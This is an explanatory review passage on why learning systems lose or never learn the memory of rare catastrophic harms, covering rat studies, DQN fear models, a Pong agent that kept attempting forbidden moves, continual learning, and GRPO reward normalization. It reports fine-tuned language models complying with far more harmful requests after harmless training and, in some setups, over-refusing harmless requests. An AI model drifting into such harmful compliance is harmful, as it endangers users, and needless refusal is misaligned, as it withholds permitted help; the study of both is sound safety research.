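| Time-outs, with extreme loss | 3 seconds | 9 seconds | 36 seconds | 240 seconds |
| Pellets, limited | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Pellets, with jackpot | 1 | 3 | 12 | 80 |

Extreme outcomes made up less than 0.5% of each rat's outcomes. Without them, time-outs average 8.7 seconds on the schedule that can produce the extreme loss, a 240-second time-out, and 9.3 seconds on the limited schedule. A rat that ignored the extreme loss should therefore prefer the schedule that can produce it. The researchers calculated that the limited schedule becomes better on average once the probability of the extreme loss reaches about 0.3%.

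Thirteen of the 20 rats avoided the holes with the extreme loss almost completely, but only partly sought the jackpot. To avoid the extreme loss, they accepted longer time-outs on most losing choices. Five others did not favor avoiding extreme losses over seeking jackpots, and kept using a hole that exposed them to the 240-second time-out. The last two were outliers, one of which strongly sought jackpots.

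Degoulet and colleagues then fitted learning models to each rat's choices. Their baseline was standard Q-learning, which keeps a running average for each action, here with separate averages for pellets and time-outs. The augmented model adds two fixed numbers, one for holes that can deliver the jackpot and one for holes that can deliver the extreme loss:

value of a hole = weighted average gain + weighted average loss + jackpot term + extreme-loss term

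Each of the last two terms is zero for holes that cannot produce its outcome. A softmax formula turns the values into choice probabilities, so better holes are more likely, but not certain, to be chosen. In a comparison that penalized extra parameters, models with the added terms fitted 17 of the 20 rats best. For 11 of the 13 avoiders, the best model left the extreme loss out of the running average and gave the dangerous holes a constant penalty. The added terms still improved the fit for 18 rats when the researchers rescaled payoffs to the range of each schedule.

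In the model, the penalty begins when the rat first experiences the extreme loss at that hole, and it never fades. With a running average, the effect of the loss wears off. If the step size is 0.1, one 240-second time-out raises the dangerous schedule's estimated average from 8.7 to about 32 seconds. After 35 ordinary time-outs, the estimate is below 9.3 seconds again, and the dangerous schedule looks better. A learner that used only this average would return to the dangerous schedule between extreme losses, unless it stopped sampling the hole entirely.

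The rats also chose the holes with limited time-outs more often in the ten choices after an extreme loss than in the ten before it, whereas jackpots had no clear effect. The increase was small, so most of the avoidance was already in place before the loss.

The training may explain why. Before the test, the rats spent four sessions with access only to the two holes that could deliver the extreme loss, and every rat experienced both extreme outcomes at least four times during training. So the study shows how rats behave after experiencing a rare loss, but not how they would find out about one.

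### How far the rat study can be trusted

The journal's editors called the work important but the evidence incomplete. One reviewer objected that the schedules differ in more than the extreme outcome. The dangerous time-out schedule also includes a 36-second time-out on a tenth of losses and is more variable overall, so the rats may have been avoiding either of those. The researchers replied that these less extreme losses do not change which schedule is better, and that preliminary results in people showed similar patterns without them. Neither point establishes what the rats were responding to.

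A more serious objection is that the researchers assigned the two options without the extreme loss to each rat's two favorite holes. The favorite hole combined limited time-outs with a possible jackpot, and the second favorite combined limited time-outs with limited pellets. A rat that merely kept visiting its favorite holes would therefore appear to avoid extreme losses. Many rats made about 90% of their choices at these two holes.

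Degoulet and colleagues answer that half the rats changed roughly 30% or more of their choices between early training and the test. This shows that the rats were flexible, but they could still have had a weaker preference for the same two holes. The modeling doesn't distinguish between the explanations either, because a constant penalty on the other two holes fits a preference for location as well as a memory of extreme loss. The shift after an extreme loss is better evidence of such a memory, though a four-minute interruption might also send a rat back to its preferred hole.

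An extreme outcome could occur only at the tenth or sixtieth choice of a sequence, so the timing was not random either. The researchers argue that the rats had not learned this timing, because they did not switch holes around those choices. Four rats met the extreme loss only once in 41 test sessions.

The reviewer and the researchers also disagree about the hot stove effect. Degoulet and colleagues argue against a strong effect because all 20 rats kept performing the task. The reviewer points out that the effect concerns particular options, so a rat that abandons a hole after an early extreme loss is an example of it. If so, an ordinary running average could explain part of the avoidance, because a rat that rarely returns to a hole has few chances to raise its low estimate of that hole.

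### Why an animal might keep a separate record

If the augmented model is right, most of these rats have a separate penalty for extreme outcomes, which a learner with one running average lacks. Degoulet and colleagues suggest that the brain may process extreme outcomes separately from ordinary ones, perhaps in the amygdala or the insula. Leaving extreme outcomes out of an average makes it steadier, and the separate penalty preserves the warning that the average would otherwise lose. Degoulet and colleagues also suggest that evolution may favor animals that avoid rare disasters, though they acknowledge that direct evidence for this is scarce.

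Not all animals give rare events extra weight. Hertwig and colleagues cite research on bumblebees, which behave as if rare food rewards were less likely than they are, possibly because they remember only a few recent flowers. Unlike the bees and the students, the rats faced outcomes more than ten standard deviations from the mean, after long training that forced them to experience those outcomes.

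A programmer could give an artificial agent a similar permanent penalty by storing one extra number per action. This would keep the agent from returning to the risky action when its running average recovers. But because the penalty begins with the first harm, it has no effect on the 61% of agents that have taken the risky action 500 times without being harmed.

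## From one number per cue to a neural network

The kind of permanent penalty that fits the rats' choices is easy to store when there are only four holes. An agent that drives a car or answers questions almost never meets the same situation twice, so storing a separate number for each situation would be little use. It has to compute its predictions from adjustable weights that many situations share, a method called function approximation. Shared weights let the agent predict harm in situations it has never met. They also let its prediction of a harm change while it is far from the danger.

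### Several cues, one prediction

The Rescorla–Wagner rule already works this way when several cues are present. Gershman writes it with a list of cue intensities x, which are zero for absent cues, and a list of weights w, one for each cue. The prediction adds up the contributions:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

After each trial, every weight changes by

Δwᵢ = α(r − V)xᵢ

This is the delta rule, which reduces the squared error. Raising wᵢ by a small amount raises V by xᵢ times that amount, so the derivative of half the squared error, ½(r − V)², with respect to wᵢ is −(r − V)xᵢ. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, subtracts a small multiple of this derivative from wᵢ. This gives the equation above, so the Rescorla–Wagner rule is gradient descent on a network with a single layer of weights.

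Because contributions add, a cue can also offset the harm that other cues predict. Suppose a tone alone precedes a harm of 100, but the tone with a light precedes nothing. The tone's weight settles at −100 and the light's at +100. If the light then appears with a different cue that also has a weight of −100, the prediction is 0, although the agent has never encountered that combination. Gershman cites experiments in which animals respond less to a different trained cue when a safety signal like the light accompanies it.

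The rule also can't learn some combinations of cues, because it adds their weights. If either of two chemicals is harmful by itself but the mixture is harmless, no pair of weights gives the right answer in all three cases. A designer could add a third feature that is present only when both chemicals are. A neural network learns such features itself, because each layer combines the outputs of the layer below, and training adjusts all the layers together. Each weight θ changes by α(r − V) · ∂V/∂θ, so a correct prediction still produces no update. An ordinary value network still outputs one average per situation or action, so it can't distinguish a steady small loss from a rare disaster with the same average.

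### How learning in one situation changes another

Suppose the network makes an error δ in situation s. Each weight changes by αδ times its derivative in s. To find the effect on the prediction in another situation s′, multiply each change by that weight's derivative in s′ and add the results:

change in V(s′) ≈ αδ · Σ ∂V(s)/∂θ · ∂V(s′)/∂θ

The sum measures how much the two situations overlap. The formula is exact for the delta rule, where the derivatives are the features, but for a deeper network it is an approximation that holds for small steps. If the agent stores a separate number for each situation, the sum is zero and nothing carries over. Researchers call the carried-over change generalization when it is useful and interference when it does damage, but the same formula describes both.

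A household robot has two features, one for being in the kitchen and one for a lit stove. The kitchen with the stove lit (1, 1) always brings a harm of 10, while the kitchen with the stove off (1, 0) is safe. If the robot starts with both weights at zero and meets only the lit stove, both weights end at −5, because both features were present at every error. The robot then correctly predicts −10 when the stove is lit, but wrongly predicts −5 when the stove is off.

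The robot now avoids the lit stove and visits only the safe kitchen, where nothing bad happens. With a step size of 0.2, its predictions change as follows.

| Visits to the safe kitchen | Kitchen weight | Stove weight | Prediction for the safe kitchen | Prediction for the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −10 |
| 1 | −4 | −5 | −4 | −9 |
| 5 | −1.6 | −5 | −1.6 | −6.6 |
| 20 | −0.1 | −5 | −0.1 | −5.1 |

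Each correction was right for the situation that caused it, but together they halved the predicted harm of the lit stove, which the robot never visited. A visit would now produce an error of about −5. Because the robot computes errors only where it goes, the prediction stays wrong.

Weights of 0 and −10 would predict both situations correctly, so the robot has enough capacity to remember the danger. If it returns to the lit stove, both weights fall by 1, and further safe visits bring the kitchen weight back to 0 while the stove weight stays at −6. After ten such harms the prediction is about −9.5, and safe visits no longer change it. This recovery depends on a feature that is present only in the dangerous situation. In a large network, ordinary experience can also change the weights that a warning depends on.

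### Agents that returned to catastrophes

The best-known demonstration of this problem is *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first appeared in 2016). The paper studies the deep Q-network (DQN), which outputs a value for each action and usually takes the action with the highest value. A DQN stores its experiences in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. When the buffer is full, new experiences replace the oldest.

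Lipton and colleagues designed a game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a slope, at a position between 0 and 1, and moves left or right by about 0.01 per turn. The reward each turn equals the position, so it is larger higher up the slope, but a player who goes past either end falls off and the game ends. A good policy is to move right when below some threshold and left when above it. The DQN soon learned to avoid the edge. With continued training, it switched to always moving right, and it continued to fall off periodically. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the DQN's failure rate settled at a constant level above zero.

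Lipton and colleagues attribute these failures to the agent's success at avoiding the edge. The agent collects no new experience of falling, and the old experience eventually drops out of the buffer. Updates elsewhere on the slope can then raise the value of moving right near the edge. A larger penalty doesn't help once the buffer contains no falls. Keeping all past experience only delays the problem. If an agent falls 100 times in its first 10,000 steps and never again, falls make up 1% of its memory then but only 0.001% after ten million steps.

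Their remedy was a second network, the fear model, which predicts the probability that the current state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps. It trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, and the dangerous ones are never discarded. The agent subtracts the fear model's output, multiplied by a constant λ, from the value it is learning. The fear model overestimates the risk because half of its training examples are dangerous, however rare danger is. If one state in a thousand is dangerous, a state of average risk gets a score of about 50%.

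This exaggeration lowers reward only slightly if good policies avoid danger anyway. Lipton and colleagues prove that when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters the danger zone with probability at most ε, an accurate fear model lowers the achievable average reward by at most λε. If λ is 40, as in their Adventure Seeker experiment, and ε is 0.001, the loss would be at most 0.04.

In Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, when the fear model predicted failure only a few steps ahead, some agents survived for millions of steps, but others kept failing because the warning came too late to keep the pole up. A 20-step range worked much better. Lipton and colleagues also tested three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. Agents with a fear model earned more reward than the ordinary DQN in all three. They also lost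 fewer lives in Asteroids, but in Seaquest they lost lives about as often.

Lipton and colleagues also trained a DQN that replayed catastrophes more often than other experiences, and it did no better than the original. If a shortage of catastrophes in the training data were the only problem, this should have helped. The fear model also penalizes the states that come before a catastrophe, when the agent can still avoid it, so its success can't be credited to better memory alone.

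### A trained Pong agent

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested the role of continued learning more directly. In their version of the video game Pong, moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen counted as a catastrophe. A person watched the agent for about four hours and blocked every catastrophic move. A classifier then learned to imitate the person and took over the blocking. For each blocked attempt, the agent received a penalty larger than anything it could gain by playing well.

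The agent learned to play Pong well but never completely stopped attempting the forbidden move. This may have been because it sampled actions from its policy, so even a very unlikely action would occasionally come up, or because training kept changing the policy. Saunders and colleagues separated these explanations by making the agent always take its most probable action, setting the learning rate to zero, or doing both.

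| Choice of action | Learning rate | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Random, following the policy | 0.0001 | 0.012 |
| Always the most probable | 0.0001 | 0.079 |
| Random, following the policy | 0 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable | 0 | 0 |

Removing the randomness while the agent was still learning did not reduce the attempts, which fell only when learning stopped. After the agent had mastered the game, the probability its policy gave to a catastrophic action still varied between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the agent was forgetting the penalty and had to attempt the catastrophe again to relearn it. Freezing the weights stops all updates at once, so the test does not identify which ones caused the attempts. But it does show that an agent that has mastered a game can become dangerous through more training in the same game, with no change in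 the rules or rewards.

The Pong result is almost the opposite of the original worry. Each attempt brought a large penalty, and the agent evidently learned from it. The agent would have been safer if it had stopped learning when the probability was 10⁻⁹.

A classifier that doesn't change while the agent trains avoids this problem. The one in Pong blocked every catastrophe, including those attempted by an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for causing them. But collecting examples for such a classifier takes a lot of human labor when catastrophes are rare. The Pong classifier needed 120 examples of catastrophes. The agent attempted one about every 166 observations at first, but only about every 100,000 once it had learned to avoid them. Saunders and colleagues estimate that starting with an agent that cautious would have raised the human labor from four hours to 110 days.

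### When the agent never sees the size of the harm

For Space Invaders, Saunders and colleagues used a DQN that clipped every reward to +1 or −1. Designers clip rewards so that one agent can learn many games with very different score ranges. With clipping, no penalty for a catastrophe could outweigh the points from the rest of the game.

Clipping can make an action with a rare, severe harm look good. In the earlier example, an action with a steady reward of 1 and a one-in-a-thousand harm of 10,000 had a true average of −9. After clipping, 999 outcomes in 1,000 count as +1 and one counts as −1, so the average is 0.998. An agent that learns this value perfectly will prefer the action to a safe one worth 0.5. More experience cannot correct the mistake, because the agent never receives the true size of the harm. Clipping the reward differs from capping the prediction error, which earlier examples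 covered, but both make a disaster look like a minor loss.

### A stored list of mistakes

A designer can also keep a record of catastrophes outside the network. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) added a table to PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. Their agent, ShieldPPO, stores each action that proves catastrophic, along with the situation in which it was taken. From then on, the program sets the probability of that action in that situation to zero, even if the network has forgotten the catastrophe.

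They tested ShieldPPO on a grid where the agent earned 10 for reaching a goal and lost 1,000 for stepping into lava. About 94% of episodes had no lava. The agent could not see the lava, only a code that identified its layout, so experience with one layout gave no information about another. ShieldPPO never repeated a mistake and was the only method to find the best policy. Every other method repeated at least one mistake within the first 200 episodes. Ordinary PPO mostly learned not to move, which avoided the lava but also gave up the goal, much like the hot stove effect.

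When ten agents shared one table, they reached the best policy about ten times as fast as ten agents with separate tables. Sharing matters even more when a harm is rare. If each try carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of harm, a single agent has a 61% chance of escaping harm over 500 tries, while ten agents with 500 tries each have about a 0.7% chance of all escaping it.

Shperberg and colleagues made three strong assumptions: that situations are discrete, that the table fits in memory, and that something tells the agent which action was the mistake. A car crash may result from a decision made many seconds earlier, and a car never meets exactly the same scene again. A neural network could replace the table and generalize to similar scenes, but then the agent might repeat mistakes. The table also works poorly for harms that occur by chance, because it bans an action permanently after one bad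 outcome. That would be right for the harm of 10,000 above, but if the harm were only 100, the action would be worth 0.9 on average, and the ban would lower the agent's average reward by 0.4 on every later trial.

### Forgetting in recent agents

The DQN and Pong results are from 2016 to 2018, but later methods have not eliminated forgetting. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars on four parking tasks that differed only in the angle of the spaces. The cars trained on one task after another, for 500,000 steps each. The study compared PPO, which discards its experience after each round of updates; SAC, which keeps a replay buffer; and Drama, which learns a model of its environment and trains a policy inside it.

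PPO and Drama lost much of their skill at the first task soon after the second began. SAC's buffer held a million experiences, so the first task's data began to drop out at step 1 million, and SAC kept the skill until about step 1.25 million. This agrees well with Lipton and colleagues' account. When the researchers mixed the four tasks, all three methods did about as well as when they learned each task separately. Like the robot in the kitchen, the networks had room for all four tasks and forgot because of the order of the data.

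Nolle and colleagues also tried elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. By the end of training, PPO's performance on earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 0.90 without EWC, and it still fell by 0.76 with the best EWC settings they found. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) also reports a partial benefit and notes that most claims of success come from simpler tasks with labeled examples.

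Such a penalty involves a compromise, as the kitchen example shows. Both weights mattered for predicting the danger, so EWC penalizes changes to both. If it pulls the kitchen weight toward −5 as strongly as the safe visits pull it toward 0, the weight settles at −2.5. The prediction for the danger is then −7.5 instead of the −5 it would be without the penalty, but the robot permanently predicts a harm of 2.5 in the safe kitchen.

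None of the parking tasks contained a rare catastrophe. The researchers also changed the tasks abruptly, whereas an agent that learns to avoid a danger changes its own data gradually. Designers of safety methods still plan for the problem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) describes an agent with separate buffers for safe and unsafe experience, much like the fear model's. Each training batch includes a fixed share from the unsafe buffer, so the agent keeps training on failures after they become rare.

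### Forgetting in language models

Language models first learn from large amounts of text, and companies then train them further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers that someone else has written. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and receives rewards for them. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods by training a model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, then testing it on unrelated older skills. Both methods produced similar gains on the new task, but supervised fine-tuning substantially weakened the older skills, while reinforcement learning hardly changed them. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found the same difference across several tasks and models.

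Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting depended on how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from its original ones. They measured this shift with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities two models give to the same answers. Reinforcement learning tends to keep the divergence small because it trains on answers the model already had some chance of giving. In a small test problem, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the training answers were chosen to keep the divergence as low as possible.

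Later evidence is less reassuring. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argued that earlier tests were too easy because they used old or very similar tasks. They trained a 4-billion-weight model on five recent tasks that combine images and text, such as medical questions, navigation and puzzles. GRPO and GSPO are reinforcement-learning methods that compare several answers to the same prompt, and CPO is the researchers' own method.

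| Training method | Average accuracy just after learning each task | Average accuracy after all five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Reinforcement learning forgot less than supervised fine-tuning here too, but it still lost 11 to 14 points without a KL penalty. The usual KL penalty discourages the model from changing its answers, but only on the current task. Luo and colleagues prove that divergence on an old task limits the loss of reward on that task, but this divergence can be large even when divergence on the new task is small. CPO instead restricts the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. When the researchers restricted the same number of randomly chosen weights, the final average was only 56.2%.

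The distinction matters for rare harms because a model's response to a dangerous prompt can change while its behavior on common prompts stays almost the same. An average over ordinary tasks would barely change.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, measured that kind of change. They trained two open models on three harmless tasks in sequence, which were writing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions. Llama-3-8B complied with 5.8% of harmful requests before this training and, averaged over the six possible task orders, 33.5% afterward. Its refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous fell from 72% to 12%. So the model had become less cautious in general rather than losing one specific lesson about harm, just as the robot's safe visits weakened a weight that the danger shared.

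Mixing 500 stored examples into each task's 5,000 prevented the damage. These examples paired harmful requests with refusals and harmless ones with helpful answers. With the strongest protection against forgetting tested across all six orders, Llama complied with 1.1% of harmful requests. But on a second test, made up of harmless requests that sound dangerous, its refusals rose from 4.8% to 10.4%. A second model, Mistral-7B, complied with 7.4% of harmful requests, down from 52.1% before any of this training, but its refusals on the second test rose much more, from 13% to 61.5%.

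The form of the original safety training may also matter. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, point out that safety training often teaches a model one stock sentence for every harmful request. Half of Llama-3-8B's refusals began with the same words. Models learned such a sentence within about 100 training steps, as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence. Zhang and colleagues argue that responses explaining the particular harm last longer because they resemble the model's ordinary language and depend on the meaning of the request.

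Their results support this only in part. After safety training, one Mistral model gave harmful answers to 24% of test requests if it had learned blunt refusals and to 11% if it had learned explanations. Further training on harmless data raised these figures to 87% and 70%. The model was still safer with explanations, but its rate of harmful answers rose nearly as much as with blunt refusals. In another of the three experiments, it rose slightly more.

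Both safety studies used supervised fine-tuning for the harmless tasks, which tends to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning, so their figures may overstate the effect of reward training alone. Their models also have only 7 to 8 billion weights, which makes them much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### Features that the network never learns

Blocking differs from forgetting in that the agent never learns the lesson in the first place. Neural networks have a close counterpart of blocking, which *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named gradient starvation.

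This effect is easiest to see in a network that sorts examples into two classes, such as dangerous and safe. In the usual form of training, the error signal that changes the network is proportional to the probability it still gives to the wrong class. This probability is 0.5 at the start. It falls to 0.01 once the network can use a single sign of danger to give the correct class a probability of 99%, so the error signal for learning about every other sign in the same example is only a fiftieth as strong.

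The 2018 analysis considers two features of the same class, one that is always present and one that accompanies it in only a fraction of the examples. The network's response to the common feature grows faster than its response to the rare one, by a factor of at least one divided by that fraction. If the rare feature appears in one example in a thousand, the response to the common feature grows at least a thousand times as fast, and as it grows it reduces the pressure to learn the rare one.

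*Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows the effect in a network with 500 hidden units that had to separate two groups of points on a plane. In one arrangement, the network needed both the horizontal and the vertical position, and it learned to use both. When the points were shifted slightly so that the horizontal position alone was enough, the network ignored the vertical position almost entirely, although that information was still there.

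The delta rule behaves similarly when one feature is weaker than another. Suppose a danger with a harm of 10 has features (1, 0.1), and both weights start at zero. Training ends when the prediction reaches −10, with weights of about −9.9 and −0.99. The strong feature then contributes −9.9 to the prediction and the weak one −0.1. If the agent later meets the same danger with only the weak feature present, it predicts only 1% of the harm.

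The features were present together from the start, whereas in Kamin's blocking experiment the animals learned one cue first. One feature reduced the error faster than the other, and psychologists call the similar effect in animals overshadowing. With squared error, the gradient can reach exactly zero, and learning about the weak feature then stops. In the classifier, the gradient only becomes very small, so the network may still learn the weak feature, but slowly.

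These demonstrations use fixed sets of examples, so they don't measure how often starvation makes a reward-trained agent unsafe. An agent that chooses its own experience could do worse, because once it avoids every danger that carries the common sign, it collects few examples that could teach it the rare sign.

### Replay that favors surprises

The second counterpart of blocking concerns which stored experiences an agent trains on again. An ordinary replay buffer picks them at random. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) proposed replaying those with the largest prediction errors, on the theory that the agent has the most to learn from them. New experiences get the highest priority, so the agent trains on each at least once. After that, an experience's priority depends on its latest prediction error.

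A harm that the agent predicts correctly then becomes a low priority for replay. *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay* (2022) describes the usual safeguard, which adds a small constant to every error and raises the sum to a power, so that every experience has some chance of being replayed. If the constant is 0.01 and the power is 0.6, the agent replays a perfectly predicted harm about a sixteenth as often as an experience with an error of 1.

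This creates a risk when weights are shared. The program updates a stored error only when it replays the experience. In the kitchen example, the stored error for the lit stove would be about 0, and would stay there while safe visits moved the prediction from −10 to −5. The experience that most needed replaying would keep the lowest priority until the small constant led to it being replayed by chance. *Understanding and Mitigating the Limitations of Prioritized Experience Replay* (Pan, Mei and colleagues, 2020) identifies such outdated priorities as one of the method's two main weaknesses. The other is that replay covers too little of the range of possible situations.

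The effect reverses for a harm that occurs by chance. Even when the prediction is accurate, the error is large for the memory of a rare harm and tiny for the harmless memories, so prioritized replay replays the harm far more often than random replay would. Pan and colleagues show that sampling in proportion to the error, while minimizing squared error, is equivalent to sampling uniformly and minimizing the cube of the error's size. If a harm of 100 had a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring, the prediction would settle at about −3.1 instead of the true average of −0.1. Designers often give frequently replayed experiences less weight to correct such distortions, and a full correction would bring the prediction back to −0.1.

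Prioritized replay thus gives a harm low priority only when the agent can tell from the situation that the harm is coming, as with the edge of the slope in Adventure Seeker. These are also the harms an agent can learn to avoid, so they disappear from its new experience.

There is little direct evidence on whether this makes agents less safe. *Experience Replay Optimization* (2019) trained a separate policy to choose which experiences an agent should replay. It chose more experiences with small errors than random replay did, contrary to the researchers' expectations. In the same control tasks, prioritized replay gave no clear benefit to DDPG, an actor–critic agent. Large errors are therefore not always the best guide to what to replay, but the researchers note that these tasks may not have contained catastrophic states.

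## Language-model training in which equal rewards produce no update

An agent with a critic learns its predictions over many trials. GRPO, the group-relative method mentioned in the last section, has no critic and instead uses the average reward of several answers to the same prompt as its baseline. When all the rewards are equal, each one matches the average, so the group produces no update. This can happen the first time a harm occurs, as if the harm had already been fully predicted.

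### How group-relative training works

For each prompt, a training step goes as follows:

1. The model writes G different answers, often 8 or 16, by sampling from its current probabilities.
2. A program or another model gives each answer a reward r.
3. The training program subtracts the group's mean reward μ from each reward and usually divides by the group's standard deviation σ.
4. The program adjusts the weights to make answers with positive results more likely and answers with negative results less likely.

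The result of step 3 is the answer's advantage:

A = (r − μ) / (σ + ε)

The constant ε is tiny and only prevents division by zero. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are harmful and get a reward of −1, while the others get 0. The mean is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each harmful answer has an advantage of −1.73 and each harmless one has an advantage of +0.58.

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive the version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation from the ordinary policy gradient. The group mean replaces the critic's estimate of the prompt's expected reward. Because the mean includes each answer's own reward, it doesn't quite meet the condition for a baseline that leaves the average update unchanged. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning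 via Text Feedback*, prove for a closely related method that this only multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/G, where G is the number of answers per prompt. With 16 answers, the update shrinks by about 6%. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, because it changes how much each prompt contributes to the update.

### A baseline without a memory

The program subtracts the group mean from the outcome, just as the Rescorla–Wagner rule subtracts its prediction V. But V carries over from one trial to the next, while the program computes a new mean for each group and then discards it.

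The first shock surprised Kamin's rats, and they came to predict shocks only after repeated pairings. In group-relative training, a harm that all the answers share produces no prediction error, even the first time it occurs. If all 16 answers to a new prompt cause a harm of H, the mean reward is −H and every advantage is zero.

The lack of memory also helps, because a group mean can't be out of date. V can lag behind a changing danger, as in the earlier example where an outdated baseline of −150 made an agent repeat a harmful action. With a group mean, if 15 answers are harmful and one is safe, the safe answer gets an advantage of +3.87, whatever happened in earlier groups.

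A critic's error identifies the step that made a harm inevitable, whereas the group mean gives every step of an attempt the same advantage. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in mathematics by having another language model judge each step of 500 solutions. Training discouraged the 51.5% of steps that were correct in solutions with a wrong final answer, and encouraged the 6.6% that were wrong in solutions with a right one. By the same logic, training encourages an agent's dangerous step when no harm follows.

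### All harmless or all harmful

Suppose each answer to a prompt is harmful with probability f, and that all harmful answers get the same reward. The chance that a group contains both kinds of answer is

1 − f^G − (1 − f)^G

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, use this formula to explain why safety training can stall. For groups of 16, it gives:

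| Probability that an answer is harmful | All 16 harmless | Mixed | All 16 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.84% | 0.16% | almost never |
| 0.01 | 85.1% | 14.9% | almost never |
| 0.1 | 18.5% | 81.5% | almost never |
| 0.9 | almost never | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| 0.99 | almost never | 14.9% | 85.1% |
| 0.9999 | almost never | 0.16% | 99.84% |

Only mixed groups produce an update from the reward. In an all-harmless group, the reward contains no information about the harm because none has occurred. The model is in the same position as an agent that has taken a risky action 500 times without harm. In an all-harmful group, the scoring program has recorded the harm 16 times, yet all 16 advantages are zero, just as they are in an all-harmless group.

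In current language-model training, the all-harmful group comes closest to the original worry, but subtracting the baseline is only part of the cause. When a model nearly always answers harmfully, training has almost no safe answers to reinforce. The same problem arises with any policy that hardly varies. A different baseline would mostly shift probability from the 16 harmful answers to other harmful ones.

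The weights can still change when a group's rewards produce no update. Other prompts in the same batch change them, because all prompts share one network. Some designers also add the usual KL penalty for drifting from the original model, or an entropy bonus for varied answers. Neither depends on whether the answers are harmful. Chen and colleagues prove that if all the answers the model can reach are equally harmful, the penalty and bonus together push it toward a flatter version of its original probabilities. Suppose the original model gives one harmful answer a probability of 80% and another 20%. If the penalty and bonus have equal weight, the probabilities move toward 67% and 33%, but both answers are still harmful. In training, Chen and colleagues observed that on difficult harmful prompts, the rate of unsafe answers stayed high while the unsafe answers grew more diverse.

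### One failure among sixteen answers

If one answer in 10,000 fails, about one group in 625 contains a failure. A run of 500 steps with 128 prompts per step has 64,000 groups. If every prompt carried this risk, about 100 groups would contain a failure. If only 1% of the prompts carried it, the expected number would be about one, and there would be a 36% chance that no group in the run contained a failure.

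Suppose a failure occurs and its reward is H below the other 15. The mean is H/16 below the reward of a success, so the failure is 15H/16 below the mean. The standard deviation is H√15/16. Dividing the failure's deviation from the mean by the standard deviation gives −√15, or about −3.87, regardless of the size of H. The table compares this with the version that only subtracts the mean.

| Size of the harm | Failure, with division | Each success, with division | Failure, without division | Each success, without division |
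|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.87 | +0.26 | −0.94 | +0.06 |
| 1,000 | −3.87 | +0.26 | −937.5 | +62.5 |

*Beyond Variance* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula and shows that the size of the penalty cancels out, apart from the effect of ε. For one failure in eight, the advantage is −2.65. Some programs use the sample standard deviation, which divides by n − 1 instead of n. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) does this too, and one failure in 16 then gets an advantage of −3.75.

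Normalization therefore amplifies a lone failure if the harm is smaller than about 4.1 and shrinks it if the harm is larger. A harm of 1 counts about four times as much as it would without the division, and a harm of 1,000 counts 1/242 as much. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the usual description, that the division makes "nearly-unanimous groups louder." This is true for the rewards of 0 and 1 that most of this research uses, but the division makes a group quieter when its lone failure is a catastrophe with a correspondingly large penalty.

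Reward clipping, covered in the last section, also hides the size of a harm, but it can make a disastrous action look better than a safe one. Normalization still discourages the lone failure, but only as much as it would discourage a trivial one.

Losing information about severity can affect where training ends as well as its speed. Suppose a model chooses between a harmless answer and a rare harmful one, with a KL penalty of weight 1. Training settles when the average effect of the reward balances that of the penalty. With the division, the odds of the harmful answer settle at about 1/48 of their original value, whatever the size of the harm. Without it, a harm of 1 reduces the odds only to about 1/2.6 of their original value, while a harm of 1,000 makes the harmful answer practically impossible.

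Severity does matter when two harms of different sizes occur in the same group, but training can then encourage the smaller harm. If one answer has a reward of −1,000, another has −1 and the remaining 14 have 0, the advantages are −3.87, +0.254 and +0.258. Training therefore encourages the minor harm almost as strongly as the harmless answers. Subtracting the mean causes this, so it happens even without dividing by the standard deviation.

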